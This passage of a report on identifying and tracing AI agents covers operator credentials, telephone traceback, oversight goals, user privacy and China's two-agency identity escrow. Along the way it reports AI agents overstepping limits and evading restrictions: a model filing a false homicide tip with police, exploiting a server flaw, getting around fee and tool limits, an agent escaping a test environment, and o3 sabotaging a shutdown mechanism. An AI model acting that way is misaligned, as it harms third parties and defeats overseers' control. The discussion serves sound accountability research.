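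The firm could also keep separate records for identifying the customer and for finding the cause of an incident. A short record with the instance identifier, the account number, the time and a hash of each signed request takes little space and reveals little about the customer's plans. The firm could keep that for a year or more, long enough to cover most stays, and delete the conversations much sooner. With only the short record, it could find the customer behind a false booking but probably not the cause. That would help the police with a fraud, but the firm would learn very little about a malfunction. For bookings, it would make more sense to keep the full session until shortly after the stay, though the customer would have less privacy.

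### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model landed on a page about a killing and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named there, although the page contained no description.

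Claude's false tip was entered in the Philadelphia police department's records, but the email announcing it went to spam. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the police learned of the tip only when the company told them on 7 October. They then found the submission, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met with Anthropic's representatives and that the department called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

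Detection took 72 days of the 81-day delay, and notification took the other nine. An operator's name on the request would have done little to shorten either part. Nobody at the police department read the tip, so nobody would have seen the name, and during the last nine days Anthropic already knew whose model it was and whom to tell.

A name could have helped in two other ways. The website's software could have checked for an agent's signature and refused the form, or sent it to a separate queue, before any person was involved. Preventing the submission this way requires knowing only that the sender is an agent. If the email had not gone to spam, a detective might have spent days looking for an invented witness, whereas a signed request would have led to Anthropic in one phone call. The trace would have ended there, because Anthropic both made and ran the model and no customer had given it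 the task.

The Philadelphia tip was one case among several. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four sorts of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages

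Some of the cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but its assessment covers only the cases it has found so far.

Finding incidents from the operator's side is slow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the break-ins during security tests came to light only after the company searched about 141,000 transcripts. That search, whose results were published in July, found three incidents but missed a batch of transcripts that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident in that batch, dating from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated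 first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. If the affected organizations had been able to see Anthropic's name on the requests, any that noticed something odd could have reported it months earlier, giving the company a date and a target to search for.

But these agents would probably not have carried a name. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A company has no reason to give a signing key to an agent it believes can't reach anyone. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had likewise escaped from a test environment. A company could make such accidents traceable by signing all traffic that leaves its network, whatever the agent is supposed to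 be doing. An agent that reached the internet by some other route would still be anonymous.

### Tracing telephone calls

For years, American telephone companies have traced illegal calls to a company rather than directly to the caller. The number on a recipient's screen is easy to fake, and a call may pass through several carriers, each of which knows only who handed the call to it. An industry group therefore asks the carrier that delivered the call which carrier it came from, then asks that carrier the same question, and so on until it reaches the carrier where the call entered the American network. That carrier knows its customer and can cut them off.

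Congress gave this process, known as traceback, a legal basis in the TRACED Act of 2019. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, chose the Industry Traceback Group to run it, and since 2024 has required all carriers to answer a traceback request within 24 hours. If a carrier doesn't cooperate, the commission can order other carriers to stop accepting its calls.

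Traceback works without any identity attached to the call, because every carrier keeps a record of the company that passed it the call. A signed credential would put the travel firm's name on every booking, so the hotel could identify the firm without questioning each intermediary. But the credential would not oblige the firm to answer the hotel's questions. No rule like the one for carriers requires the firm to respond within a day, and the hotel has far less leverage over the firm than a regulator has over a carrier it can disconnect.

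Traceback also has the weakness of any scheme that traces only as far as a company. It identifies the carrier that let the call in, and investigators then depend on how well that carrier checked its customer. A caller who used a shell company can set up another one and sign up with a different carrier.

Chan and colleagues imagine how agent IDs would change such an investigation in a scam-call scenario. Some victims complain to the telephone company, which passes the matter to the police. The police take the sub-agents' IDs from the call records and contact the operators, perhaps with a warrant for their logs. Links from the sub-agents lead the police to the original agent, whose operator knows who the user is. Unlike in most of the hotel's possible cases, the police need the user's name here, because the user's instruction caused the incident.

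Chan and colleagues then ask whether the police could have managed without IDs. If the telephone company had recorded the sub-agents' internet addresses, the police could have asked internet providers who was using those addresses. Chan and colleagues therefore concede that, on a conservative view, IDs could save time here without necessarily making possible "something that was otherwise impossible".

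The concession matters less because operators may delete their logs before the police finish tracing the addresses. Suppose operators keep sessions for 30 days, and tracing the addresses through several providers, with a warrant for each, takes six weeks. The police would identify the operators nearly two weeks after the logs were deleted. With IDs in the call records, they could contact every operator on the first day and ask it to preserve the sessions while they applied for warrants.

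The scenario assumes the scammer uses operators that issue IDs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the scammer could choose operators that don't, or run the agents without an outside operator. They suggest that telephone companies could require an ID before connecting an agent. But a scammer could sign up as an ordinary customer, and the company would then have to recognize from the calls that an agent was making them.

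## Which oversight goals the name of the business serves

When the police investigate scam calls, the operator's name gives them a way to reach the user. A hotel with 300 false bookings mainly wants someone to stop the agent and may never need the user's name. How well a verified business serves oversight therefore depends on the goal.

### Stopping a faulty agent and keeping it out

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues imagine a malfunctioning recommendation agent that spams discussion forums, overloads other services with malformed requests, and tries to hijack other AI agents, while its user notices nothing.

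Services have some defences even without an ID. A forum can revoke the access key it gave the agent or block the internet address that the requests come from, but the agent can carry on at services it hasn't tried yet. The key is also specific to that forum, so if twelve forums have complaints, nobody can tell that they concern the same agent. The services could alert the user instead, but someone with many agents running in the background may not be paying attention. Chan and colleagues see IDs as a useful backup here but concede that it is unclear how much damage such disruption would do.

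The forums mainly need the operator's name to get this agent shut down. They can send the operator the messages and their times, and the operator can look for the session. An instance identifier makes the search faster and more reliable. If the operator runs 5,000 copies of the same product, several may have posted to the forum in the same minute, and without the identifier the operator might stop the wrong one.

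Keeping the agent out of other services takes more than the operator's name, unless the business itself is the abuser. As with the booking sites, blocking the operator would turn away all of its customers, so the forums need the instance identifier to block only the faulty copy. That is enough for a malfunction, because the user has no reason to evade the block. A spammer could evade it by starting a new session, which comes with a new instance identifier. To prevent this, the operator would have to attach an identifier that persists across sessions, such as a pseudonym for each customer account. The spammer could still sign up with a competitor, and blocking them there would take an identifier that several operators share.

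### Compensation and the user at fault

The operator's name is usually enough for a victim to start seeking compensation, as in the case of the 300 bookings. *How to Count AIs* notes that a claim can fail even when the victim knows whom to blame, because that party may be abroad, dead, hard to locate or out of money. A know-your-business check helps to locate the company but doesn't test whether it could pay.

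The operator's name leads to a malicious user only if the operator knows its customers, and a free service that asks only for an email address may know very little about them. A user can also spread a scam across five operators and look like a small customer to each. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission faces a similar problem with traders, and Chan and colleagues point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that it collects identifying information about those above a set volume so that it can combine each trader's activity across accounts and brokers. Detecting the scam would likewise require a user identifier that all five operators recognize. A threshold like the commission's could limit the identifier to heavy users, so most customers would stay unnamed.

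### Safety certificates

The operator's name helps someone check a certificate that covers the business. If a regulator licenses firms to run agents in finance or medicine, for example, a client can look up a firm's licence by name. But safety test results apply to one version of a system, so a service that wants to rely on them needs the system identifier. The results may no longer hold once the firm replaces the underlying model.

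Some certificates would cover a single running copy of an agent. In another scenario from *IDs for AI Systems*, someone is about to send sensitive information to another person's agent and wants to be sure that nobody has hijacked it. A trusted third party reads the agent's interaction history, finds no hidden instructions and adds a certificate to the agent's ID. The third party could also send the certificate directly, but the person receiving it would still need an identifier to know that it belongs to this agent. The check reduces privacy because the third party sees the whole history, so Chan and colleagues suggest that it could test the agent's behaviour instead. Either way, the certificate can quickly become out of date, since the agent may read a malicious page a minute later.

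### Counting agents and seeing harm among them

Governments and the public may also want to know how far agents have spread into high-risk settings, and *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that summary statistics from agent identifiers could show this. The operator's name helps, but counting agents takes more information. A bank has to know which requests come from agents, and it needs an instance identifier to tell whether 3,000 requests came from 3,000 agents or from one that kept retrying. The operator's name gives a statistics office a firm to ask for totals, which reveal nothing about individual customers. The name also suggests what the agents do if the operator is a travel firm, but not if it runs a general-purpose assistant.

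Registrations are a poor measure of how many agents are active. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites research that found many registrations on ERC-8004, a blockchain-based system for registering agents, were placeholders with no active agent behind them.

Some harms appear only when many agents act at once. Chan and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs set off a destabilizing feedback loop, and also discuss agents that collude to keep prices high. Suppose 200 hotels use pricing agents from 40 operators, and all the agents raise prices for the same weekend. Each agent's records show an ordinary decision. To notice the pattern, someone has to pool records from many operators and look for signs such as prices that move together. Instance identifiers would show which agents had dealt with one another.

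All 200 agents may run on the same model and share its weaknesses, so the names of their 40 operators could mislead an investigator into assuming 40 independent decisions. The investigator would learn more from the name of the model.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib add the goal of giving the agent itself a reason to behave, which no business name can serve. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal, so that the law can hold that person responsible. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting actor that has coherent goals and that the law could reward or punish. A verified operator supplies much of thin identity.

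The case for thick identity begins with the fact that firms can't fully supervise their agents. An agent's goals come from its training, the operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, and nobody fully controls how these combine. Even a careful firm will fail to foresee some of its agents' decisions, and checking every one could cost more than the agent saves. *How to Count AIs* compares this with a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart, it would do nothing to deter the employee, who could most easily have prevented the killings.

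The argument also assumes that agents respond to penalties. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reason that a system that pursues goals will adjust when the payoff of an action changes. In their view, if a fine takes away money that an agent needs for its task, a competent agent will avoid the offence, whether or not it cares about the law or feels anything. They offer sceptics an interactive simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal payoffs change. But a model that reacts to payoffs in a simulation may not react the same way in real use. A booking agent whose session lasts ten minutes would need information about a penalty that arrives months later, and a goal that depends on what happens then.

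Finally, the penalty has to fall on the right agent. *How to Count AIs* illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences and leave Betty free to carry on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, and copies of an AI model could fit either case.

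Nobody knows how to tell which AI is behind an agent's actions. An agent may consist of a swarm of copies, include models from different companies, or have every part replaced over time. *How to Count AIs* cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib read this as a sign that some models extend their concern to their copies, but a change of wording in a prompt is weak evidence for that. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the literature assumes an answer to what counts as one language model but has no framework for counting them.

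*How to Count AIs* proposes the A-corp, in which control of a shared budget would determine which AIs are grouped together. AIs would share their budget only with AIs whose goals they trusted, and groups that chose badly would run out of money. The surviving A-corps would then behave like single agents that the law could fine.

Other scholars want responsibility to stay with people. The legal scholar Jack Balkin holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among people when AI systems cause harm. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial systems already constrain much bad behaviour by agents, and that people and the firms that deploy agents should remain responsible.

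Gong takes a middle position. The legal principal stays responsible and the agent need not become a legal person, but records should show which agent acted, under what mandate, with which tools and on what evidence. One account may host several agents with different permissions, so knowing the account isn't enough. Gong's version of "Know Your Agent" has five checks:

- **Identity:** who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it
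- **Capability:** what the agent can technically do
- **Authority:** what it has permission to do
- **Provenance:** how a particular action came about
- **Recourse:** who can stop the action, dispute it or put it right

The operator's name meets much of the first goal and helps with the last. The other three need more detailed records, but none of them requires punishing an agent.

The Wal-Mart comparison also has a weakness, since an employer can't rewrite an employee's mind but the travel firm can change its agent's instructions, take away its tools, cap its bookings or replace the model. If a court makes the firm pay for 300 false bookings, the firm has a reason to make these changes, and a cap works whatever the agent's goals are. The case for thick identity is stronger for agents that run for months on their own money with little supervision, or whose owners have disappeared.

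Giving such agents something to lose may have side effects. Pearson (2026), in *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, describes Argentine president Javier Milei's offer of a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents, which could have no human shareholders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it, since it has no money to lose and no body to imprison. According to Pearson's summary, Salib and Goldstein replied by suggesting that it be given a bank account. A court could then seize its money, but an agent desperate to keep that money would also have a reason to hide its offences.

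### The goals side by side

| Goal | What the operator's name does | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching someone who can stop the agent | Enough, if the operator answers | An instance identifier speeds up the search |
| Blocking repeat abuse across services | Enough only if the business is the abuser | An instance identifier for a malfunction; a lasting user identifier for a deliberate abuser |
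| Compensation | Enough to make a claim | A defendant with money or insurance |
| Checking safety certificates | Enough for a licence that the business holds | A system identifier for test results; an instance identifier for a check against hijacking |
| Statistics on agent use | Gives officials a firm to ask | A sign that an agent acted; an instance identifier to avoid double counting |
| Finding a malicious user | Leads to a company that may know | The operator's customer records; a shared identifier if the user spreads the abuse over several operators |
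| Seeing harm among many agents | Little, and it may mislead | The name of the model, instance identifiers and pooled records |
| Giving the agent itself reasons to behave | Nothing | A lasting identity for the agent |

The business's name alone is enough for only two of the eight goals, reaching someone who can stop the agent and getting compensation, and for parts of two others. Adding system and instance identifiers covers most of the first five goals without naming any user, so the claim that naming the operator serves most oversight goals is much more plausible for a credential that includes these identifiers. Counting goals also treats them all as equally important, though a hotel will need to stop a faulty agent far more often than a regulator will need to investigate collusion.

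### How often the name would be enough

The claim that operators' names are enough to trace most incidents is about frequency, and a simple formula shows what it requires. An incident is traceable through the operator only if four things are true:

- *c*: the agent presented a credential
- *r*: the business behind the credential is real
- *l*: the logs still exist
- *a*: the operator answers

If each letter stands for the probability of that condition, given that the earlier ones hold, the share of incidents that the operator's name covers is

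coverage = c × r × l × a

With invented values of 0.7 for *c* and 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 for the other three, coverage is about 54%, which is barely "most". It falls below half if *c* drops below 0.65 and the others stay the same.

The success rate also depends on the goal. A service can block an operator with only the credential, which works in 70% of cases. Reaching someone who can stop the agent doesn't require old logs, so it works in about 60% of cases. The conditions may also be correlated. If every firm that kept its logs also answered, *a* would be 1 and full coverage would rise from 54% to 60%.

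People who intend harm mainly lower *c*, by running an agent themselves or choosing an operator that issues no credentials. This costs them almost nothing as long as services accept agents without credentials. Lowering *r* takes a front company, which costs some money and leaves documents behind. The other two conditions depend mostly on the operator, and a user can't delete an honest firm's logs.

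Suppose agents present a credential in 90% of accidental incidents but only 20% of deliberate ones, with the other values unchanged. Coverage is then about 69% for accidents and 15% for deliberate harm, so the name covers most incidents only if fewer than about 36% of them are deliberate. This calculation overstates the scheme's coverage, because wrongdoers who present a credential are also more likely to have a front company behind it.

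### What incident databases can show

Nobody appears to have measured these four probabilities for agents. The nearest evidence comes from public databases of AI incidents, which record the companies involved when known. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, collects mostly media reports and lists the developer separately from the deployer, its term for whoever is responsible for the system in use.

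Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. In almost 45%, the developer and the deployer were the same. In 9.4%, neither was known, so the deployer was known in at most about 91%. Deepfakes, convincing AI-made imitations of real people, accounted for 80% of the incidents in which neither was known. In one, a caller cloned a man's voice and persuaded two Canadians that their son needed money for legal fees.

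A newer and larger collection shows the gap for deliberate harm more clearly. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three public databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 and labeled them mostly with language models. They classed 3,828 incidents, or 43%, as the work of malicious actors or misuse. For 1,706 of those, about 45%, the records listed no organization that had provided or deployed the AI system. If 43% of agent incidents were also deliberate, the invented values above would give an overall coverage of about 46%.

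These figures can't be used directly as *c*, because most of the incidents don't involve agents that book, buy or send messages. They include Tesla crashes, harmful chatbot answers, faked images and phone calls with cloned voices. Such a call carries no credential that a victim could check. The databases also record who reporters eventually thought was involved, which may have taken months to establish, but not whether a victim could have read the name from a request at the time.

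The word "deployer" can mislead too. In April 2026 hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts, including those of the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. In this report's terms the hackers were users, and knowing Meta's name did not help find them. Anyone counting the database's entries that name a deployer should check how many of those deployers are businesses that ran the system.

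The selection of incidents is also skewed. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Richards and colleagues add that nearly all the reports are in English and that surprising or controversial events are more likely to make the news. A story about a well-known company is probably easier to publish than one about an unknown culprit, which would inflate the share of entries that name someone.

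*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that even a database that overcounts some incidents is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many AI harms go unreported. That supports using the databases for minimum totals but not for proportions, since accidents and deliberate harm may go unreported at very different rates.

The databases do give reason for caution about *a*, the chance that the operator answers. Richards and colleagues found that knowing the responsible party was not associated with better accountability. One party was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a recorded response. Editors had tagged 163 reports as official responses, but 97% of those reports did not meet the database's own definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers.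 Only 48 incidents had any tagged response, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a known company often says little unless someone can compel it.

Companies seldom volunteer the information either. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so the low number doesn't show that they broke a rule.

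*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used systems in six categories, including their legal details, their safety measures and how they interact with other services. It also tracks which information developers publish. An index like this can show whether the makers of major products offer a way to recognize their agents, but not how many requests arrive with a valid credential. Because it deliberately covers a small number of systems in depth, a travel firm's booking agent would probably not appear in it.

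The services can best measure *c*. A card network or a large booking site could take the agent transactions that led to complaints and count how many carried a valid credential, with separate counts for fraud and mistakes.

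## What users give away, and who may learn their names

If a credential names only the travel firm, a hotel can learn from it only that a request came from one of the firm's 40,000 customers. How well this protects a customer depends on what else is in the hotel's records and who can get the firm's list of names.

### Hiding in a crowd

Suppose a booking site stores the time of each request, the firm's name and an identifier for the customer's agent that stays the same for months. An employee of the site wants to know what an acquaintance has been searching for, and the acquaintance mentions having just used the agent. If 40,000 of the firm's customers use their agents on the site about once a month on average, at times spread evenly over the month, the site's records for any 22 minutes will contain about 20 other customers. The employee then has roughly a 5% chance of guessing the right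 identifier.

The following week she mentions another search. Each of the 20 has about a one in 2,000 chance of matching that time too, so on average 0.01 of them will. In 99 cases out of 100, only her identifier appears in both periods. The employee can then read everything the site has stored under it, including searches she never mentioned.

If a firm has *N* customers and a share *q* of them matches each event, the expected number of other customers who match *k* independent events is

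(N − 1) × q^k

The result depends heavily on how precisely the observer knows the time. On any one day, about one customer in 30 uses the agent.

| Events tied to one identifier | Other customers who match, time known to 22 minutes | Other customers who match, only the day known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,333 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 44 |
| 3 | Practically none | 1.5 |
| 4 | Practically none | 0.05 |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) warns that the timestamps and details in incident reports could help outsiders identify users. Identification is harder if public reports give the day instead of the minute, but four events known to the day identify a customer almost as surely as two known to the minute.

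If the agent got a new identifier for each session, the second event would be nearly useless. The employee would have 21 sessions from Tuesday and 21 from the following week, with no way to tell which of the 441 possible pairs belonged to the same person.

The calculation can overstate or understate how easily a user can be identified. It overstates the risk when people have regular habits. If a quarter of the people who search during one coffee break also search during the next week's, the second event leaves five other people instead of almost none. It understates the risk when the user belongs to a group smaller than the whole customer list, as is usually the case. If the site also records the language of each request and only 200 customers use Finnish, a single timed event leaves 0.1 other people on average. The risk also depends on the time, since someone who searches on a Friday evening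 along with 3,000 others is much harder to identify than someone who searches at four in the morning.

Services still want a lasting identifier to keep out abusers, and the firm can give each service one that works only there. The firm hashes a secret key together with the customer's account number and the hotel's web address. This gives the customer a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit to one hotel but differs between hotels. Two hotels that pool their records can't match the pseudonyms, and neither can work back to the account without the firm's secret key. The drawback is that a hotel can't use the pseudonym to tell whether a customer has abused another hotel. A booking site that handles 500 hotels counts as one service, so a long history can still build up there under one pseudonym.

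### When the crowd is one person

A self-employed translator who uses an agent to find clients and buy software cannot be anonymous among colleagues, because the verified business is the translator. The credential may contain the translator's name. Even if the business has an invented name, the company register will often list a single director and an address.

This may be acceptable for the business's own dealings, since clients and suppliers normally learn whom they are dealing with. But if the same agent also books the translator's medical appointments, the clinic's website and any company that tracks visits to it receive a verified name. The translator could use a consumer assistant for personal errands and hide among its millions of users, but self-employed people often don't keep work and personal tasks separate.

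Exempting one-person businesses from the naming requirement would protect them, but it would also give criminals an easy way to hide, since a front company can have a single director. A narrower exception would let the platform that runs the agent show its own name for low-stakes requests, such as price comparisons, and disclose the translator's business only when the agent signs a contract or contacts people.

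An agent can also reveal its owner by what it does. He and colleagues give examples of an agent that books one household's appointments and an agent that trades one firm's inventory, and they concede that no identity system can prevent this. The travel agent is just as revealing if it searches every other Friday for a flight from Turku to the town where a customer's parents live, because those searches can point to one family even if the customer uses a pseudonym.

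### What an agent gives away besides a name

A browsing record shows which websites someone visited. Flanagan worries that an agent's requests may also show what the person was trying to do, the constraints they faced and the decisions they were willing to delegate. She lists tasks people might give an agent, such as navigating websites that a disability makes hard to use, looking for a new contract without telling current clients, finding affordable housing and working out whether they can afford to retire. Companies already track web browsing and sell what they infer from it, and they could infer much more if they could connect one person's agents across services. She points out that services can recognize software as an agent without identifying its user, but the information they exchange to trust the agent could make it possible to identify that person.

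A signed permission with a €300 limit lets a hotel catch a booking over that amount, but it also reveals how much the customer is prepared to pay. A hotel that planned to charge €240 now has a reason to ask for €300. The travel firm could keep the limit to itself and answer only yes or no when the hotel proposes a price. The hotel could still find any whole-euro limit from €1 to €512 with nine questions, by halving the range each time. To prevent this, the firm would have to restrict the number of questions or notice the pattern.

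Commercial incentives make such behaviour likely. Flanagan observes that an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement challenges some existing business models. A website that loses advertising income this way has more reason to profit from what the agent's requests reveal.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) compares the danger of agent identifiers to that of cookies, the small files that let companies follow people across websites. Even if an ID contains nothing about the user, services can record where it has appeared. An agent that runs for months could reveal a great deal about its user's preferences. Advertisers might then get the agent to recommend their products, and political groups might try to affect how the user votes.

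They also worry that services will rank users. If some information about users correlates with fraud, operators will feel pressure to attach it to IDs, and services may then turn away people who have done nothing wrong. They compare this to software for detecting toxic language that was biased against African American English. They add that using information about users this way could be unjust even if it did predict fraud.

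Naming only the operator makes it harder for hotels to rank individual customers, but it doesn't remove the incentive to rank them. If a hotel treats all of the travel firm's requests with suspicion after a few frauds, 40,000 customers get worse treatment. The firm then has a reason to score its customers and drop the ones who look risky. A customer it wrongly drops may never learn why, and the hotel won't know about it. Any rule that holds operators responsible for their users should therefore let customers appeal such decisions.

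### Who can open the operator's records

The travel firm holds the list that matches agents to customers, so anyone who obtains it can identify the customer behind each agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) notes that once people delegate many activities to agents, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. Agents may be easier to watch than people because operators act as intermediaries, a position that governments or operators could abuse for surveillance. Hackers could also steal the list.

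Police usually need some form of legal order to get a user's information from a company. American law lets them get a subscriber's name from an email company more easily than the contents of the subscriber's messages, which generally require a warrant. It is less clear whether running an agent brings a travel firm under that law.

Private parties can also seek names and records through the courts. If the Lisbon hotel sues the travel firm over the 300 bookings, the firm may have to hand over the session log as evidence. If the hotel wants to sue the customer, in some countries it can ask a court to make the firm disclose the name. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and seek a subpoena to the company that knows the defendant's identity, as copyright owners have done for years to get names from internet providers. English courts can order a company that has become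 mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. A customer's spouse or employer might also seek the records in a divorce or dismissal case unrelated to the agent's conduct.

The breadth of a request matters as much as who makes it. Asking which account was behind instance 7f3a91 at 19:04 exposes one customer, but asking for everyone who searched for a certain hotel during the week of a burglary could expose hundreds, nearly all of them innocent. American police have made similarly broad demands of Google, asking which phones were near a crime scene.

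Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the detail and the number of records an investigator can see. Investigators might get totals, individual records without names, or records that identify people. They might see all the records, search them with approved queries, or request specified records after giving a compelling reason. They should get the least information that serves a legitimate purpose, perhaps with a third party approving the release of a name. A statistics office can work with totals, and the operator can add small random errors to hide any one person's contribution. Investigating the hotel's complaint requires the record of one session without a name, while a fraud investigation requires one name.

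These limits work only if people follow them, and a court can override an operator's privacy promises. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used its articles without permission. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in that case to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed chats within 30 days after a user deleted them. The order covered its consumer products and businesses that used its API, except businesses with an agreement that OpenAI would store none of their data. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

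The newspaper had no complaint against any of these users and didn't need their names. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names and addresses helps, but a request for a wheelchair-accessible room near a named hospital on a given date can still identify one family, as in the crowd calculation.

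The case also shows that an operator doesn't fully control its customers' records. If the travel firm had built its agent on OpenAI's models without a no-storage agreement, OpenAI would have had to keep its copy of the text even if the firm deleted its own logs every night. Customers therefore need to know how long both the firm and the model developer keep records.

An operator can still reduce what a demand or a leak exposes. It can delete conversations early and keep only a record of which account sent each request. It could leave the account list with a separate custodian, so that anyone who stole the session logs would get account numbers without names. It can also publish how many demands it receives and, where the law allows, notify the customers affected.

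### China's two-agency system

The Chinese identity system that He and colleagues describe splits the link between an agent and its owner across two government agencies. This is a form of identity escrow, in which a third party keeps a person's identity and releases it only under set conditions. The agent runs on a computer, phone or rented server that its owner controls, so there is no operator between the owner and the agent.

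The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's online identity service, checks who people are. The State Information Center, a public institution affiliated with the government's economic planning agency, records which agents belong together. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which administers the .cn domain, gives each agent a public address that looks like an email address. CNNIC holds no data about owners.

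An individual links an agent to their identity in three steps:

1. The owner opens the State Information Center's app, which redirects them to the ministry's identity service. The ministry verifies them, including by a face scan.
2. The ministry sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. The number stays the same for this person at the Center, while any other organization gets a different number for the same person.
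3. The owner installs the Center's connector, a piece of software that gives the agent access to the identity system. The agent creates its own pair of keys, and the Center records the public key and issues a credential stating that the agent has a verified owner.

The owner goes through the identity check once and repeats only the last step for each new agent. The proof that the agent shows with each call contains neither the owner's name nor the reference number. Services that don't require accountability may accept calls without this proof.

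To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose number it is. The authority can then connect the agent to a name, but the Center never learns the name and the ministry never learns which agent was involved.

The China Organization Data Service fills the ministry's role for organizations. It checks them against the official registration data it manages for companies and other bodies.

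### What the split protects and what it leaves open

He and colleagues compare their design with a single identity database protected by access rules. In their design, a thief or dishonest employee at the ministry would find people's names but not their agents, while one at the Center would find agents but not names. Linking an agent to a name requires two legal orders and leaves a record at each agency. Other organizations get different reference numbers for the same person, so they can't use those numbers to match that person's records.

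The agent's public address is a weaker point, because it stays the same at every service. Several services could combine their records of one agent into a detailed profile, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The crowd calculation then applies in full, so two well-timed events could be enough to pick out a known person's agent and reveal its history at all of those services. An agent that shows its operator's name but uses a new identifier for each session could protect a user from curious companies better than an anonymous agent with a permanent address.

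The Center can also link all of one person's agents through the reference number. He and his colleagues admit that this gives the Center a pseudonymous profile of the person, and that a single order to the ministry would reveal the person's name. Giving each agent a separate number would prevent this, but would make it harder to revoke credentials and to trace a person with several agents.

Half of the link can sometimes identify an owner without the other half, so their claim that it is useless alone overstates the protection. Suppose someone steals the Center's database, and one of the agents in a group books appointments for an identifiable household. The thief can work out who owns that agent from its behaviour, and so who owns the rest of the group, without the ministry's help.

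The main limit is that one state controls both agencies. He and colleagues say that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both, and that no technical barrier would stop them from making improper requests or requesting many people's identities at once. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to check whether the traces were proper. An overseer who could do this could also identify people. The system doesn't notify people it helps to trace, and neither agency knows that a trace has identified someone.

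The Center can also technically cut off all of a person's agents at once. Its rules allow this only after a formal request from an authorized government agency, but He and colleagues report that it isn't settled which agencies qualify or how a person could appeal. People whose faces the ministry's software fails to recognize can't link an agent, and such failures are more common in some demographic groups. He and colleagues expect a critic to conclude from all this that the design is "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They answer that it is defensible only where courts and other institutions credibly constrain the authorities that trace people.

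In 1997 and 2015, Hal Abelson and other computer security experts argued against escrow and other ways of building guaranteed government access into encrypted systems. They argued that such access creates a valuable target for attackers, makes systems more complex and therefore less secure, and sets a precedent that other governments can follow. He and colleagues think that splitting the data answers the objection about a single target and partly answers the one about complexity, but they concede that the design does not address the one about precedent.

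That last objection matters a good deal for agents, because a government that copied the technical design without independent courts would get a register of who owns which agent, and the people it traced would have no remedy. He and colleagues also warn that, within one country, officials might first trace serious criminals and later use the system for minor infractions and routine surveillance. They call for safeguards the system doesn't yet have: an independent oversight body, regular reviews with expiry dates for tracing powers, and published statistics on traces.

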